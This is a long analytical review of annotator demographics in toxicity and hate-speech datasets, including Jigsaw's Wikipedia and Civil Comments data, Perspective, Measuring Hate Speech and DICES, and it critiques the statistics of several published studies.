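Binns and colleagues used the toxicity file to test whether a classifier inherits the norms of the people who labelled its training data. They chose gender mainly because it allowed large, equal samples, and they stated that they were not trying to draw general conclusions about gender and offence.

In this early audit of annotator groups, the researchers kept only comments that at least one man and one woman had judged. For each comment, they drew ten of the men's judgements at random, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did the same with the women's judgements and with a balanced mix. They repeated this to make ten training sets of each kind, then trained a simple classifier on each of the 30 sets. Each classifier assigned weights to words and pairs of words. The researchers tested every classifier on new comments, using men's,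 women's and mixed labels in turn as the correct answer.

The table shows the average share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught.

| Training labels | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 42.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| Men's | 42.0% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| Mixed | 45.2% | 49.8% | 54.6% |

Classifiers trained on women's labels performed almost the same as those trained on men's. The choice of test labels mattered more. Both kinds of classifier detected a smaller share of the comments that women found toxic than of those that men found toxic, by about four percentage points.

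Binns and colleagues write that both kinds of classifier could be considered unfair to women because they produce more false positives when judged by women's labels, but the table shows that the problem is mostly missed toxic comments. These classifiers wrongly flagged only slightly more harmless comments by women's labels (2.5% to 2.7%) than by men's (2.2% to 2.6%). Classifiers trained on mixed labels missed fewer toxic comments but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (3.0% to 4.7%).

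Noisier labels from women, rather than a difference in norms, might explain the whole gap between men's and women's test labels. If the gender shares hold for judgements as well as for people, the average comment had about three women and five or six men among its ten annotators. Drawing ten judgements from three women repeats the same three opinions, and an average of three opinions is noisier than an average of five or six. Any classifier will appear to do worse against noisier labels. Women also agreed with each other slightly less than men did (an alpha of 0.468 against 0.494), which would add to the noise. A fairer test would draw equal numbers of men and women for each comment, without repeating anyone.

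Men's and women's average ratings were also very close, with women rating comments 0.043 points less toxic on the five-answer scale. With so many comments, the difference is statistically clear, but it is too small to be much use to a moderator judging a particular comment.

Gender may have been a weak attribute to test in this pool. Al Kuwatly and colleagues trained classifiers on personal-attack labels from annotators in different demographic groups, and reported significant performance differences associated with first language, age and education. These attributes are harder to balance than gender, but the 2017 file contains all three.

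### What the competition data left out

In December 2017 Jigsaw released Wikipedia comments on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The documentation of TensorFlow's replica, *wikipedia_toxicity_subtypes*, lists everything in the released files. They contain 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments, each with an identifier, its text, its language and six labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. Each label is 1 if most annotators chose it and 0 otherwise. The files contain no vote shares, annotator identifiers or annotator demographics.

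Competitors therefore could not use these files to repeat the comparison by Binns and colleagues. They also could not train on vote shares, although Wulczyn and colleagues had found earlier the same year that shares produce better classifiers.

In an article written the month the competition opened, Munro responded to criticism of the annotator pool by suggesting that researchers compare labels by annotators' gender, age, education and first language. If men and women differed, researchers could recalculate each label from equal numbers of both. The proposal was sensible, but it needed the missing data in the figshare files. Even with those files, rebalancing would have meant discarding many judgements. If annotators received comments at random, only about 13% of comments had five or more women among their ten annotators. For a typical comment, researchers would have to discard the judgements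 of two or three men and everyone of unknown gender, leaving about six of the ten.

TensorFlow's documentation links to the figshare record, where the demographics remained public, but people could train a toxicity classifier without following the link. The competition version became the basis for widely used tools. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the most used open alternative to Perspective is Detoxify, a classifier trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions on Kaggle. The first is the competition described above. Another, with comments in Turkish, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and French, also came with only a majority label for each comment. The remaining one used Civil Comments.

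### Civil Comments and its identity columns

Civil Comments, now closed, was a commenting platform for news sites. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), a Jigsaw paper, introduced a dataset of 1,804,875 comments from online forums, 8% of them toxic. A Kaggle competition used the dataset (Jigsaw, *Research*). Jigsaw also released the individual judgements, but no annotator attributes.

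The dataset's columns with names like "female", "black" and "muslim" record who is mentioned in a comment, not who wrote or annotated it. Jigsaw showed annotators about 450,000 of the comments and asked questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" Annotators chose from a list covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability.

The columns are also only a rough guide to the target group, because a comment can mention a group without attacking it, for example by defending same-sex marriage. Jigsaw used models to preselect some of the 450,000 comments as likely to mention an identity, so they are not a random sample.

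Comments that mention certain groups are toxic much more often than average. The rate is 13.7% for comments that mention women, 21.3% for transgender people and 28.4% for gay people. A classifier can learn from this to treat the word "gay" as evidence of toxicity, and will then flag harmless comments that contain it.

### Three metrics for the people a comment mentions

Borkan and colleagues designed metrics to detect this error without fixing a threshold, the score above which a moderator would remove a comment. The metrics are based on the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Each metric restricts where the two comments come from, using either the subgroup, which contains comments that mention a given group, or the background, which contains all others.

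| Metric | The toxic comment comes from | The harmless comment comes from | A low value means that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The subgroup | The subgroup | The classifier cannot tell toxic from harmless comments about this group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The subgroup | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The subgroup | The background | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

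Suppose a classifier gives two toxic background comments scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and two harmless background comments 0.1 and 0.2. Among comments that mention gay people, two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.7, and two toxic ones 0.85 and 0.9. The subgroup AUC is 1, because both toxic comments that mention gay people score higher than both harmless ones. The BNSP AUC is also 1. But the BPSN AUC is 0.75, because one of its four pairs is in the wrong order. The harmless comment at 0.7 scores higher than the toxic background comment at 0.6, so any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment would also flag the harmless one.

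Perspective's first toxicity model gave harmless sentences containing some identity terms scores that were too high. Borkan and colleagues tested it on 77,000 simple sentences made from templates, half of them toxic, with 50 identity terms. Among sentences containing "homosexual", the model separated toxic from harmless ones well, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98. But its BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC, which compares harmless sentences containing the term with toxic sentences without it, was only 0.43, meaning the harmless sentence usually scored higher. The BPSN AUC was 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian".

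To fix this, Jigsaw added training data in which comments with these words were toxic no more often than other comments. In the sixth version of the model, the three BPSN values were 0.91, 0.84 and 0.98. On Civil Comments, the metrics improved mainly for comments shorter than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the data. They changed little across comments of all lengths. The short-comment metrics for Black and Asian people also did not improve, and Jigsaw had not added harmless examples for those groups.

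The three AUC metrics miss some differences. If harmless comments about a group score 0.3 instead of 0.1, but every toxic comment scores above 0.6, all three metrics are perfect. Borkan and colleagues added a pair of metrics for such cases, the average equality gaps, which compare toxic comments only with toxic comments and harmless only with harmless. For toxic comments, the formula is:

positive average equality gap = 1/2 − P(a background comment scores higher than a subgroup comment, when both are toxic)

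The gap is 0 if neither kind of comment tends to score higher, and it approaches 0.5 if comments about the group always score higher. A gap without ordering errors makes little difference to a site that removes everything above 0.6, but a site that sorts comments by score would push harmless comments about the group down the page.

All five metrics measure whether the classifier works as well on comments about a group as on other comments, not whether members of that group agree with the classifier. Like other target-group audits, they rely on the aggregated label. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable labels, but argue that collecting many judgements per comment reduces the problem. More judgements help against careless mistakes, but if the annotator pool contains few gay people, asking more people from the same pool won't give gay annotators' views more weight.

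### The same comments judged by three pools

Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, collected data to test whether members of a group agree with a classifier. They took 25,500 comments from Civil Comments: 8,500 that mention African Americans, 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people and 8,500 that mention neither. A contractor recruited three pools of annotators in the United States, one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ and a control pool as neither. Five people from each pool judged every comment, and the Specialized Rater Pools dataset contains all 382,500 judgements.

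The researchers compared the pools using an odds ratio for each type of label. A value below 1 means the control pool was less likely than the other pool to apply the label.

| Label | Control compared with LGBTQ pool | Control compared with African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
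| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these differences are small. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 would put the control pool at 19.3%. The ratios for threats are further from 1, but threats were rare.

The differences are also probably less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Hundreds of people made the 382,500 judgements, so each judged many comments, and a few unusually strict annotators could shift the average of a whole pool. The overall test for each label has three degrees of freedom, too few to estimate how strict each annotator was, so the analysis treats the judgements as more independent than they are.

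Pools with similar average ratings could still disagree strongly about particular comments. Goyal and colleagues used a four-point toxicity scale and found that each specialized pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on about 12% of comments. The disagreements went in both directions, but the control pool more often called these comments toxic (7.2% of them, compared with 4.5% for the African American pool).

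In some examples, the specialized pool seems to have disagreed with the control pool because it better understood what the writer meant. One commenter wrote, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control annotators called this toxic, and none of the LGBTQ annotators did. Another commenter said that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American annotators called this toxic, and none of the control annotators did.

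But chance alone would produce many such disagreements. If half of all people, whatever their group, would rate a comment "toxic" (−1) and half "not toxic" (1), the average ratings of two pools of five drawn from the same population would differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. About once in 500 such comments, everyone in one pool would choose "toxic" and everyone in the other "not toxic", so this would happen about ten times in a set of 5,000 evenly divided comments. Goyal and colleagues chose their examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, where chance disagreements are especially likely to appear. They did not compare two control pools with each other, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect from chance.

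They also report that 71% of the comments with high disagreement mention an identity, compared with about 50% of those on which the pools' averages were identical, and conclude that specialized pools are particularly useful for such comments. However, two thirds of the sample had been selected for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly above what a random draw would give. The clearer finding is that comments without identity mentions were easier to agree on, which might also have been true within a single pool.

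The researchers then trained three copies of BERT, a widely used language model, each on the labels from one pool. They compared the copies with Perspective on three test sets: the template sentences, Civil Comments and HateCheck, a collection of short test cases for hate-speech classifiers. The table shows AUCs.

| Model | Template sentences | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control model | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
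| LGBTQ model | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American model | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The LGBTQ model did best on HateCheck, beating even Perspective, which Jigsaw had trained on far more data, but it did worst on Civil Comments. Of the three new models, the African American model was the best on Civil Comments and the worst on HateCheck. The BPSN AUCs for the template sentences were also mixed. Compared with the control model, the LGBTQ model handled harmless sentences containing "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim" better, and those containing "gay" slightly better. The African American model did better on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". Each pool had only one model, so some of these differences may come from randomness in training.

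A bigger obstacle to interpreting the table is that none of the three test sets used labels from the specialized pools. A high score on Civil Comments means agreement with its original annotators, so the LGBTQ model's low score could mean that it learned badly or that it learned a view those annotators did not share. The released data would allow a more direct test, in which researchers score Perspective, or any other classifier, against each pool's labels on the same 25,500 comments and compare the results. Goyal and colleagues did this only for a few examples. They hope researchers will eventually report which classifier performs best and "according to whom". Others have since audited Perspective against more detailed annotator profiles from other datasets.

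The pool labels don't distinguish lesbians from gay men or transgender people, and the control pool combines everyone who is neither African American nor LGBTQ. Annotators who are both African American and LGBTQ were assigned to only one pool, and the researchers asked the contractor to cap them at 20.1% of the LGBTQ pool and 6.75% of the African American pool. Their judgements count towards one identity, and data users can't tell which judgements are theirs. The contractor kept the information about individual annotators and gave the researchers pseudonymous labels, which protects annotators' privacy but prevents anyone from checking whether a difference between pools actually reflects politics, education or gender.

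Recruitment may also have made the pools more alike than the communities they represent. All annotators were between 18 and 35. They had to answer at least 75% of 50 screening questions the way Jigsaw expected, and the contractor picked the people with the highest scores. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the screening to avoid imposing an answer on annotators, but the screening still favored people who shared Jigsaw's general idea of toxicity. The 2022 definition also refers to "people" leaving a discussion, whereas the Wikipedia annotators had considered whether a comment would make them personally leave. Some annotators may therefore have answered for an average reader, which would reduce any difference between pools.

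### Perspective and its closure

Perspective, the product that connects these datasets, is a free online service that Jigsaw and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team launched in 2017. Websites and researchers send it short texts in any of 18 languages, and it scores each text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for related attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. At its peak in 2021 it processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* used it to moderate comments.

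Perspective also became a standard research tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. In 83 of them, researchers tested Perspective against a benchmark. In 50 they used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, in 61 to evaluate language models, and in 29 to remove toxic text from their training data. Its scores have therefore influenced some chatbots. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text by or about gay people, a model trained on the filtered data sees less of that text, and a safety test that relies on Perspective won't reveal the loss.

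Despite publishing so much data, Jigsaw has not documented the demographics of Perspective's annotators. The 2017 file describes the people who labelled Wikipedia comments, who may not resemble those who labelled later training data. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure Perspective's biases but not explain them. When Perspective flags too much African American English, for instance, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is who the annotators were, what instructions they received or which texts they saw.

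Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. An audit of Perspective is therefore valid for the date the auditor ran it.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective, which will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and will not help users move to another tool. It cites lower demand for a standalone service now that AI has advanced.

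Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they ask Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines. Researchers will still be able to compare the saved scores with the judgements of different groups in any of these datasets that include annotator attributes. But they won't be able to score new texts, including any labelled by future annotators with known backgrounds, unless Jigsaw releases the models.

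## Large corpora with detailed annotator profiles but few annotators per text

The annotator pools of Goyal and colleagues reveal only one thing about each person's identity. Two larger public datasets link every judgement to the annotator's answers to a detailed questionnaire. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people rate the toxicity of 107,620 comments. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus of Sachdeva and colleagues contains 135,556 judgements of 39,565 comments. Both teams recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace similar to CrowdFlower.

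| | Toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Twitter, Reddit, 4chan | Twitter, Reddit, YouTube |
| Annotators per comment | Five | About 3.5 on average, very unevenly spread |
| Attributes in both | Age, gender, transgender identity, race, sexual orientation, education, politics | The same |
| Attributes in one only | Importance of religion, parenthood | Religion, income |
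| Experiences and opinions | Having seen or been the target of toxic comments; views on technology, on how serious a problem toxicity is and on who should deal with it | None |

With these profiles, researchers can compare groups that earlier datasets did not record, such as parents or atheists. They can do this reliably only by averaging over many comments, because most comments have five annotators or fewer.

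### Why Kumar and colleagues chose five

In this descriptive annotation task, each participant rated how toxic they personally found each of 20 comments, from "not at all" to "extremely". To decide how many people should rate each comment, Kumar and colleagues first collected ten ratings for each of 200 comments. They then checked how many ratings it took for the share of people who chose "moderately toxic" or worse to come within 10% of its final value. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five for 78%, so they chose five.

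This test overstates how adequate five ratings are, because the final value already includes the first five. If half of all people would call a comment toxic, the share among five random annotators has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The pilot also measured the opinion of the whole pool, so it did not show how many ratings a researcher would need from, say, women or Black annotators.

The team used Perspective scores to select comments that people were likely to disagree about, and half of the dataset scored between 0.5 and 0.8. All five annotators gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Disagreement is probably less common among ordinary comments.

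The same five people rated all 20 comments in a block, so 107,620 comments require 26,905 completed surveys. The published number of participants is only 17,280, so some people presumably took part more than once. *Are we chasing ghosts?*, a 2026 study of annotator disagreement by Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, reports that a few comments have far more than five ratings, in one case 650, and describes this as a likely data error. Users should count the ratings in the file before relying on the nominal five.

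### Which annotators rate more comments as toxic

Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait changes the odds that an annotator rates a random comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant.

| Annotators | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Have been a target of toxic comments | Have not | 1.48 |
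| Advanced degree | High school | 1.37 |
| Parents | Not parents | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Neither | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Have seen toxic comments online | Have not | 0.78 |

If annotators who are not LGBTQ+ call 25% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.64 means that otherwise similar LGBTQ+ annotators would call about 35% toxic. This gap is much larger than the one Goyal and colleagues found between their screened LGBTQ and control pools.

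Several of the strongest predictors are missing from most other datasets. A researcher with data on only age, gender and race would have missed religion, parenthood and experience of harassment. The harassment results need some caution because participants answered those questions after the rating task, and the comments they had just read may have influenced their answers.

The paper's main text reports no significant gender differences, but the appendix gives p-values of 0.001 for women and 0.003 for non-binary people, both below the paper's threshold of 0.01. The odds ratio is close to 1 for women (0.95) and 0.71 for non-binary annotators. The effect for non-binary annotators is larger than that of race, though they made up only about 1% of participants.

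### Testing Perspective and Instagram

Kumar and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the annotators' median ratings. Only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher had a median rating of at least "moderately toxic." Of the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most, 82% contained profanity that annotators did not mind, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!" Of the 100 that it underrated most, 39% were attacks on women, minorities or LGBTQ+ people.

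The much smaller Instagram test examined a feature that warns users who are about to post a comment resembling previously reported abuse. The researchers posted 150 comments with a median rating of "very toxic" or higher, and 50 harmless ones, to an account with no audience. The warning appeared for 41 of the toxic comments (27%) and none of the harmless ones. The paper's introduction describes the 27% as a share of the comments that most participants considered toxic, but the sample included only the most toxic of these.

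Neither test compares annotator groups. Kumar and colleagues came closer when they asked whether Perspective would work better with different thresholds for different people. They tried to predict whether an annotator would want to see a comment, and looked for the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of relevant comments found). The best single threshold for everyone had an accuracy of about 37%. When each annotator had their own threshold, average accuracy rose to 68%. The paper calls this relative increase an 86% improvement.

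The improvement looks large mainly because the shared threshold performed so poorly. Its precision of 35% and accuracy of 37% imply that it filtered out nearly everything, although annotators wanted to avoid only about a third of the comments. A system that filtered nothing would have been right about 65% of the time, almost as often as the individual thresholds. The team also appears to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same small set of ratings, which exaggerates the benefit.

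Kumar and colleagues claim in their introduction that setting thresholds by demographic group gives a 22% improvement, but their detailed results range from a 2.7% decrease for race to a 20.6% increase for age, with no change for politics or LGBTQ+ identity. They conclude that individual preferences matter more than group membership. Their data probably support this, but the comparison favours individual thresholds, because thousands of them can fit chance variation much better than a few group thresholds can.

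### A hate-speech score that adjusts for the annotator

In Measuring Hate Speech, annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanized a group or called for violence. They also marked which groups the comment targeted. Sachdeva and colleagues combined the answers into a single score using a Rasch model, a method from educational testing. When several examiners mark essays, a Rasch model can estimate both the quality of each essay and the strictness of each examiner, so that students don't lose marks for getting a strict one.

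For two neighbouring answers to a question, k − 1 and the more hateful k, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* gives the model as:

log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ is the difficulty of the question, which is higher for a question about genocide than for one about insults. The annotator's "severity", α, is their reluctance to call comments hateful, and τ reflects how rarely people choose answer k over the one below it. Suppose θ is 2, δ is 1 and τ is 0. An annotator with a severity of 0 is 2.7 times as likely to choose the more hateful answer as the milder one, while an annotator with a severity of 1 is equally likely to choose either. The model therefore predicts milder answers from the second annotator and does not lower the comment's score because of them.

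The model can compare annotators' severity only if many of them judge the same comments, so each annotator received 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set of 70. According to UC Berkeley's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, a score above 0.5 roughly means hate speech, and one below −1 means supportive speech or speech against hate.

The adjustment makes the score unsuitable for an annotator-group audit. If most older annotators are reluctant to call comments hateful, the model treats that reluctance as annotator severity and removes its effect from the score. An auditor has to use the original answers, which are in the public file. The model gives each annotator only one severity, so it cannot represent someone who is quick to recognize antisemitism but slow to recognize sexism. A later version adds terms for how annotators respond to comments about particular groups.

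Sachdeva and colleagues removed 24% of the original 11,143 annotators before the release, for reasons such as answering too fast, too erratically or too uniformly. They also removed people with extreme severity, some of whom may have been careless and some sincere, so the release lacks some unusual opinions. Their paper reports 8,472 remaining annotators, while the dataset card lists 7,912. The lower number better fits the published average of about 17 judgements per annotator.

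The reference set also inflates the average of 3.5 annotators per comment. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports more than 200 annotations for each of the 70 reference comments. If nearly all annotators' six reference judgements remained after filtering, the number would be above 600, and about a third of all judgements would concern these 70 comments. The other comments would then average just over two annotators each.

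### Annotators who share the target's identity

Because Measuring Hate Speech records both who judged a comment and whom it targets, researchers can test whether people are more sensitive to hate against their own group. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, compared the labels of annotators who have a given trait with other annotators' labels on the same comments. They calculated two numbers:

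prevalence = pairs of labels that differ / all pairs

intensity = (pairs in which the group's label is more hateful − pairs in which it is less hateful) / pairs that differ

Suppose that Jewish and other annotators agree in 70 of 100 pairs, the Jewish annotator chooses the more hateful label in 20, and the other annotator does in 10. Prevalence is then 0.3 and intensity is 10/30, or 0.33.

Annotators who shared the target's identity gave significantly different labels from other annotators for 16 of 29 identities, seeing more hate in ten cases and less in six. Most of these differences were mild, with an intensity of at most 0.25 in either direction, but those for transgender people, seniors and Mormons were larger. The common assumption that members of a targeted group will notice more hate therefore holds for only some groups.

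The team also tested all 1,950 combinations of annotator trait and target group and found significant differences in 900. Transgender women, for example, were especially likely to see hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people. Results like this one are based on very few people. The paper lists 4,880 "labels" for transgender women judging comments about gay people, but its gender counts include at most 67 transgender annotators of any gender. Even if all 67 had judged 26 comments each, they would have produced only 1,742 labels. The 4,880 must therefore be pairs of labels, which the paper's pseudo-code also counts.

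Counting pairs gives the reference comments far more weight than ordinary ones. If 600 people judged a comment and 60 of them belong to the group in question, the comment produces 60 × 540 = 32,400 pairs, while an ordinary comment with two annotators produces at most one. For any target group that appears in the reference set, the result may largely describe how people reacted to a few comments.

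This may help explain why Giorgi and colleagues contradict Kumar and colleagues on age and education. Both teams found that religious annotators flag more. But Giorgi and colleagues found that young adults and people with a PhD tended to see less hate than others in Measuring Hate Speech, while Kumar and colleagues found that young adults and people with advanced degrees flagged more in the toxicity data. Annotators also answered different questions, since a comment can be toxic without being hate speech, and only Kumar and colleagues held other traits constant. Anyone who used just one of these datasets to decide whether a moderation system neglects older or younger people could reach the wrong conclusion.

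### Disagreement that no group of annotators can explain

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos ask how much disagreement researchers can trace to annotator groups at all. They measure polarization, meaning the extent to which ratings cluster around separate opinions. Their measure, nDFU, starts at the most common rating and moves outwards along the scale. If there is a single cluster, each further rating is no more common than the one before it. A rise indicates a second cluster:

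nDFU = largest rise when moving away from the most common rating / share of annotators who chose the most common rating

Suppose five people rate a comment from 1 to 5, and their ratings are 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5. The most common rating is 1, with a share of 0.6. The largest rise in share is from 0 at rating 4 to 0.4 at rating 5, so nDFU is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. If the three people who chose 1 are men and the other two are women, polarization among the men is 0, and gender could explain the disagreement.

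If the ratings are instead 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, nDFU for the whole panel is 1. The measure needs at least three people, and it is at least 0.5 for every group of three or more from this panel. For example, the ratings 1, 1 and 3 give (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos call the polarization that remains "inherent polarization". No attribute could explain it, even if the dataset recorded everything about these five people.

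They found inherent polarization in many comments from Kumar and colleagues' dataset and from a smaller dataset by Sap and colleagues (2022), which has about six annotators per comment, but none in DICES, a chatbot-safety dataset with about 70 to 120 annotators per conversation. The DICES result follows from arithmetic, because on a five-point scale at least three of any 11 annotators must choose the same rating, and those three count as a group without polarization even if they have nothing else in common. The comparison therefore shows that five annotators can be too few, but not that demographic groups explain the disagreements in DICES.

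To estimate how many annotators are enough, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos drew samples of different sizes and measured how much the polarization estimates varied. Beyond about 20 annotators per comment, the estimates became only slightly more stable. They conclude that researchers need no more than 20. Only DICES has panels large enough for this test, and most of its items show little polarization, so 20 may be too few for heated arguments between people. (The paper's overview table swaps the two versions of DICES. As its appendix table correctly shows, the version with 350 conversations has 123 annotators for each, and the version with 990 has about 73.)

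One might hope to make up for small panels by pooling the ratings of many comments, but opposite disagreements then cancel out. If men rate one comment 5 and women rate it 1, and they do the reverse for another, both groups have the same pooled ratings. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos instead measure polarization within each comment and then average the results. Their statistic, apunim, compares polarization within a real group with the average for random groups of the same size:

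apunim = (polarization within the group − polarization within random groups) / (1 − polarization within random groups)

In Kumar and colleagues' data, the value was 0.21 for African American annotators and 0.53 for transgender annotators, though the second figure appears to rest on only 31 judgements. According to the paper, a positive value means that a group disagrees with everyone else, and a negative value means that its members disagree among themselves. But the printed formula reverses the signs, so that greater disagreement within the group makes the value positive. Until someone checks the published code, readers cannot tell whether transgender annotators were unusually united or unusually divided.

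### Why more comments do not solve the problem

The number of comments determines how well researchers can estimate a group's average behaviour. Kumar and colleagues had about 2,800 LGBTQ+ annotators, plenty to find out whether LGBTQ+ people rate more comments as toxic overall. But researchers can only learn what LGBTQ+ people think of one particular comment if several LGBTQ+ annotators rate it, and adding 100,000 other comments to the dataset does not help with that.

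nDFU requires at least three annotators from a group. The next table shows how often a comment would have that many if comments went to annotators at random, using the group sizes reported by Kumar and colleagues.

| Group | Share of annotators | No member among five | At least three among five | At least three among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 3% | 54% | Over 99% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 29% | 18% | 15% | 96% |
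| LGBTQ+ | 16% | 42% | 3% | 64% |
| Non-binary | 1% | 95% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

For LGBTQ+ annotators, 3% of the dataset is still about 3,400 comments. But because each panel of five people rated the same 20 comments, these would come from only about 170 panels. For non-binary annotators, there is probably no such panel.

Three people are also far too few to represent a group. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another consider a comment toxic. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 93 annotators from each group. The panels of 20 that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos recommend are much smaller than that. They may be enough to find patterns across a dataset, but not to reliably tell whether two groups judge a single comment differently.

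The 70 reference comments in Measuring Hate Speech come closest, with perhaps 65 to 70 Black annotators each. But the whole dataset has only 51 Middle Eastern and 28 Pacific Islander annotators, or about four and two per reference comment. Sachdeva and colleagues also chose these comments as good examples of different levels of hatefulness, so the comments may provoke less disagreement than borderline cases.

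Combining attributes leaves even less data for each group. The categories that Kumar and colleagues used for eight demographic attributes, including age and gender, can be combined into 5,184 profiles, or about one for every three annotators. Profiles this specific could also make individual annotators easier to identify.

### What researchers do with thin data

Researchers who need several judgements per comment often discard most of a dataset. *Rating the Raters* uses 5,990 comments from Measuring Hate Speech that have at least four annotators, most of whom agree on the target. In the April 2026 study *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin removed annotators with fewer than 20 labels, hate-speech comments with fewer than two annotators, and toxicity comments with fewer than four. This left 8,897 hate-speech comments (22% of the corpus) and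 7,730 toxicity comments (7%). They write that 6,227 and 4,638 remained, but their table shows that these figures cover only the training sets.

These rules do not explain why so little of the toxicity data remained. In Kumar and colleagues' design, five annotators rated each comment and each annotator rated 20 comments, so nearly all the data should have passed. Either Zhang and Çöltekin started from a sample, or the public file is less regular than the original paper suggests.

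They used the remaining data to train models that predict each annotator's label from the text and the person's profile. Their best model learns to place annotators who agree close together and those who disagree far apart. It reached an F1 score of 0.73 on hate speech, compared with 0.61 for a model that learned each annotator's habits without demographic information. But almost all the annotators in the hate-speech test set were also in the training set, and their profiles are so detailed that the model may have partly learned to recognize individuals instead of learning how groups judge.

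Other researchers merge groups. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* divides the annotators of Measuring Hate Speech into White people and people of colour. This produces two large groups, but it assumes that Black, Asian and Native American annotators are similar enough to be treated as one group.

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, November 2026) presents a model that predicts how annotators of a given race would judge a comment about a given racial group. The model excludes Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because many combinations of annotator race and target group had too few judgements. Even among the four remaining groups, Asian annotators contributed only 621 judgements of comments about Asian people, while White annotators contributed 5,501.

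Their model handles this by learning one component for each annotator group and one for each target group, rather than one for each of the 16 combinations, so it can use data from other combinations when one has few examples. In tests on annotators who shared the target's race, it reached an average F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for a model given only the target.

The test results for small groups are still uncertain. The model found 70% of the comments about Black people that Black annotators considered toxic, but only 53% of the comments about Asian people that Asian annotators considered toxic. Gupta and colleagues reserved a fifth of the comments for testing, which leaves about 124 judgements by Asian annotators of comments about Asian people. If half of those judgements were "toxic", the 53% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The paper gives a margin of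 one point, but this covers only the variation between training runs.

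## DICES: chatbot safety judged by a balanced pool of annotators

The corpora of Kumar and colleagues and of Sachdeva and colleagues contain many comments but few judgements of each. DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) was designed to collect many judgements of fewer items. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how 123 people each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, producing 43,050 judgements. With five annotators per conversation, the same number of judgements would have covered 8,610 conversations, more than the roughly 8,000 in the collection from which the 350 were sampled.

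DICES is a level 4 release and allows closer comparisons between groups than any dataset discussed so far, although its groups are still small.

### Two sets of conversations

The conversations in DICES come from a collection in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies over at most five turns. The DICES annotators saw the whole conversation but were asked to rate only the chatbot's last reply. The dataset has two parts, named after the number of conversations in each.

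| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
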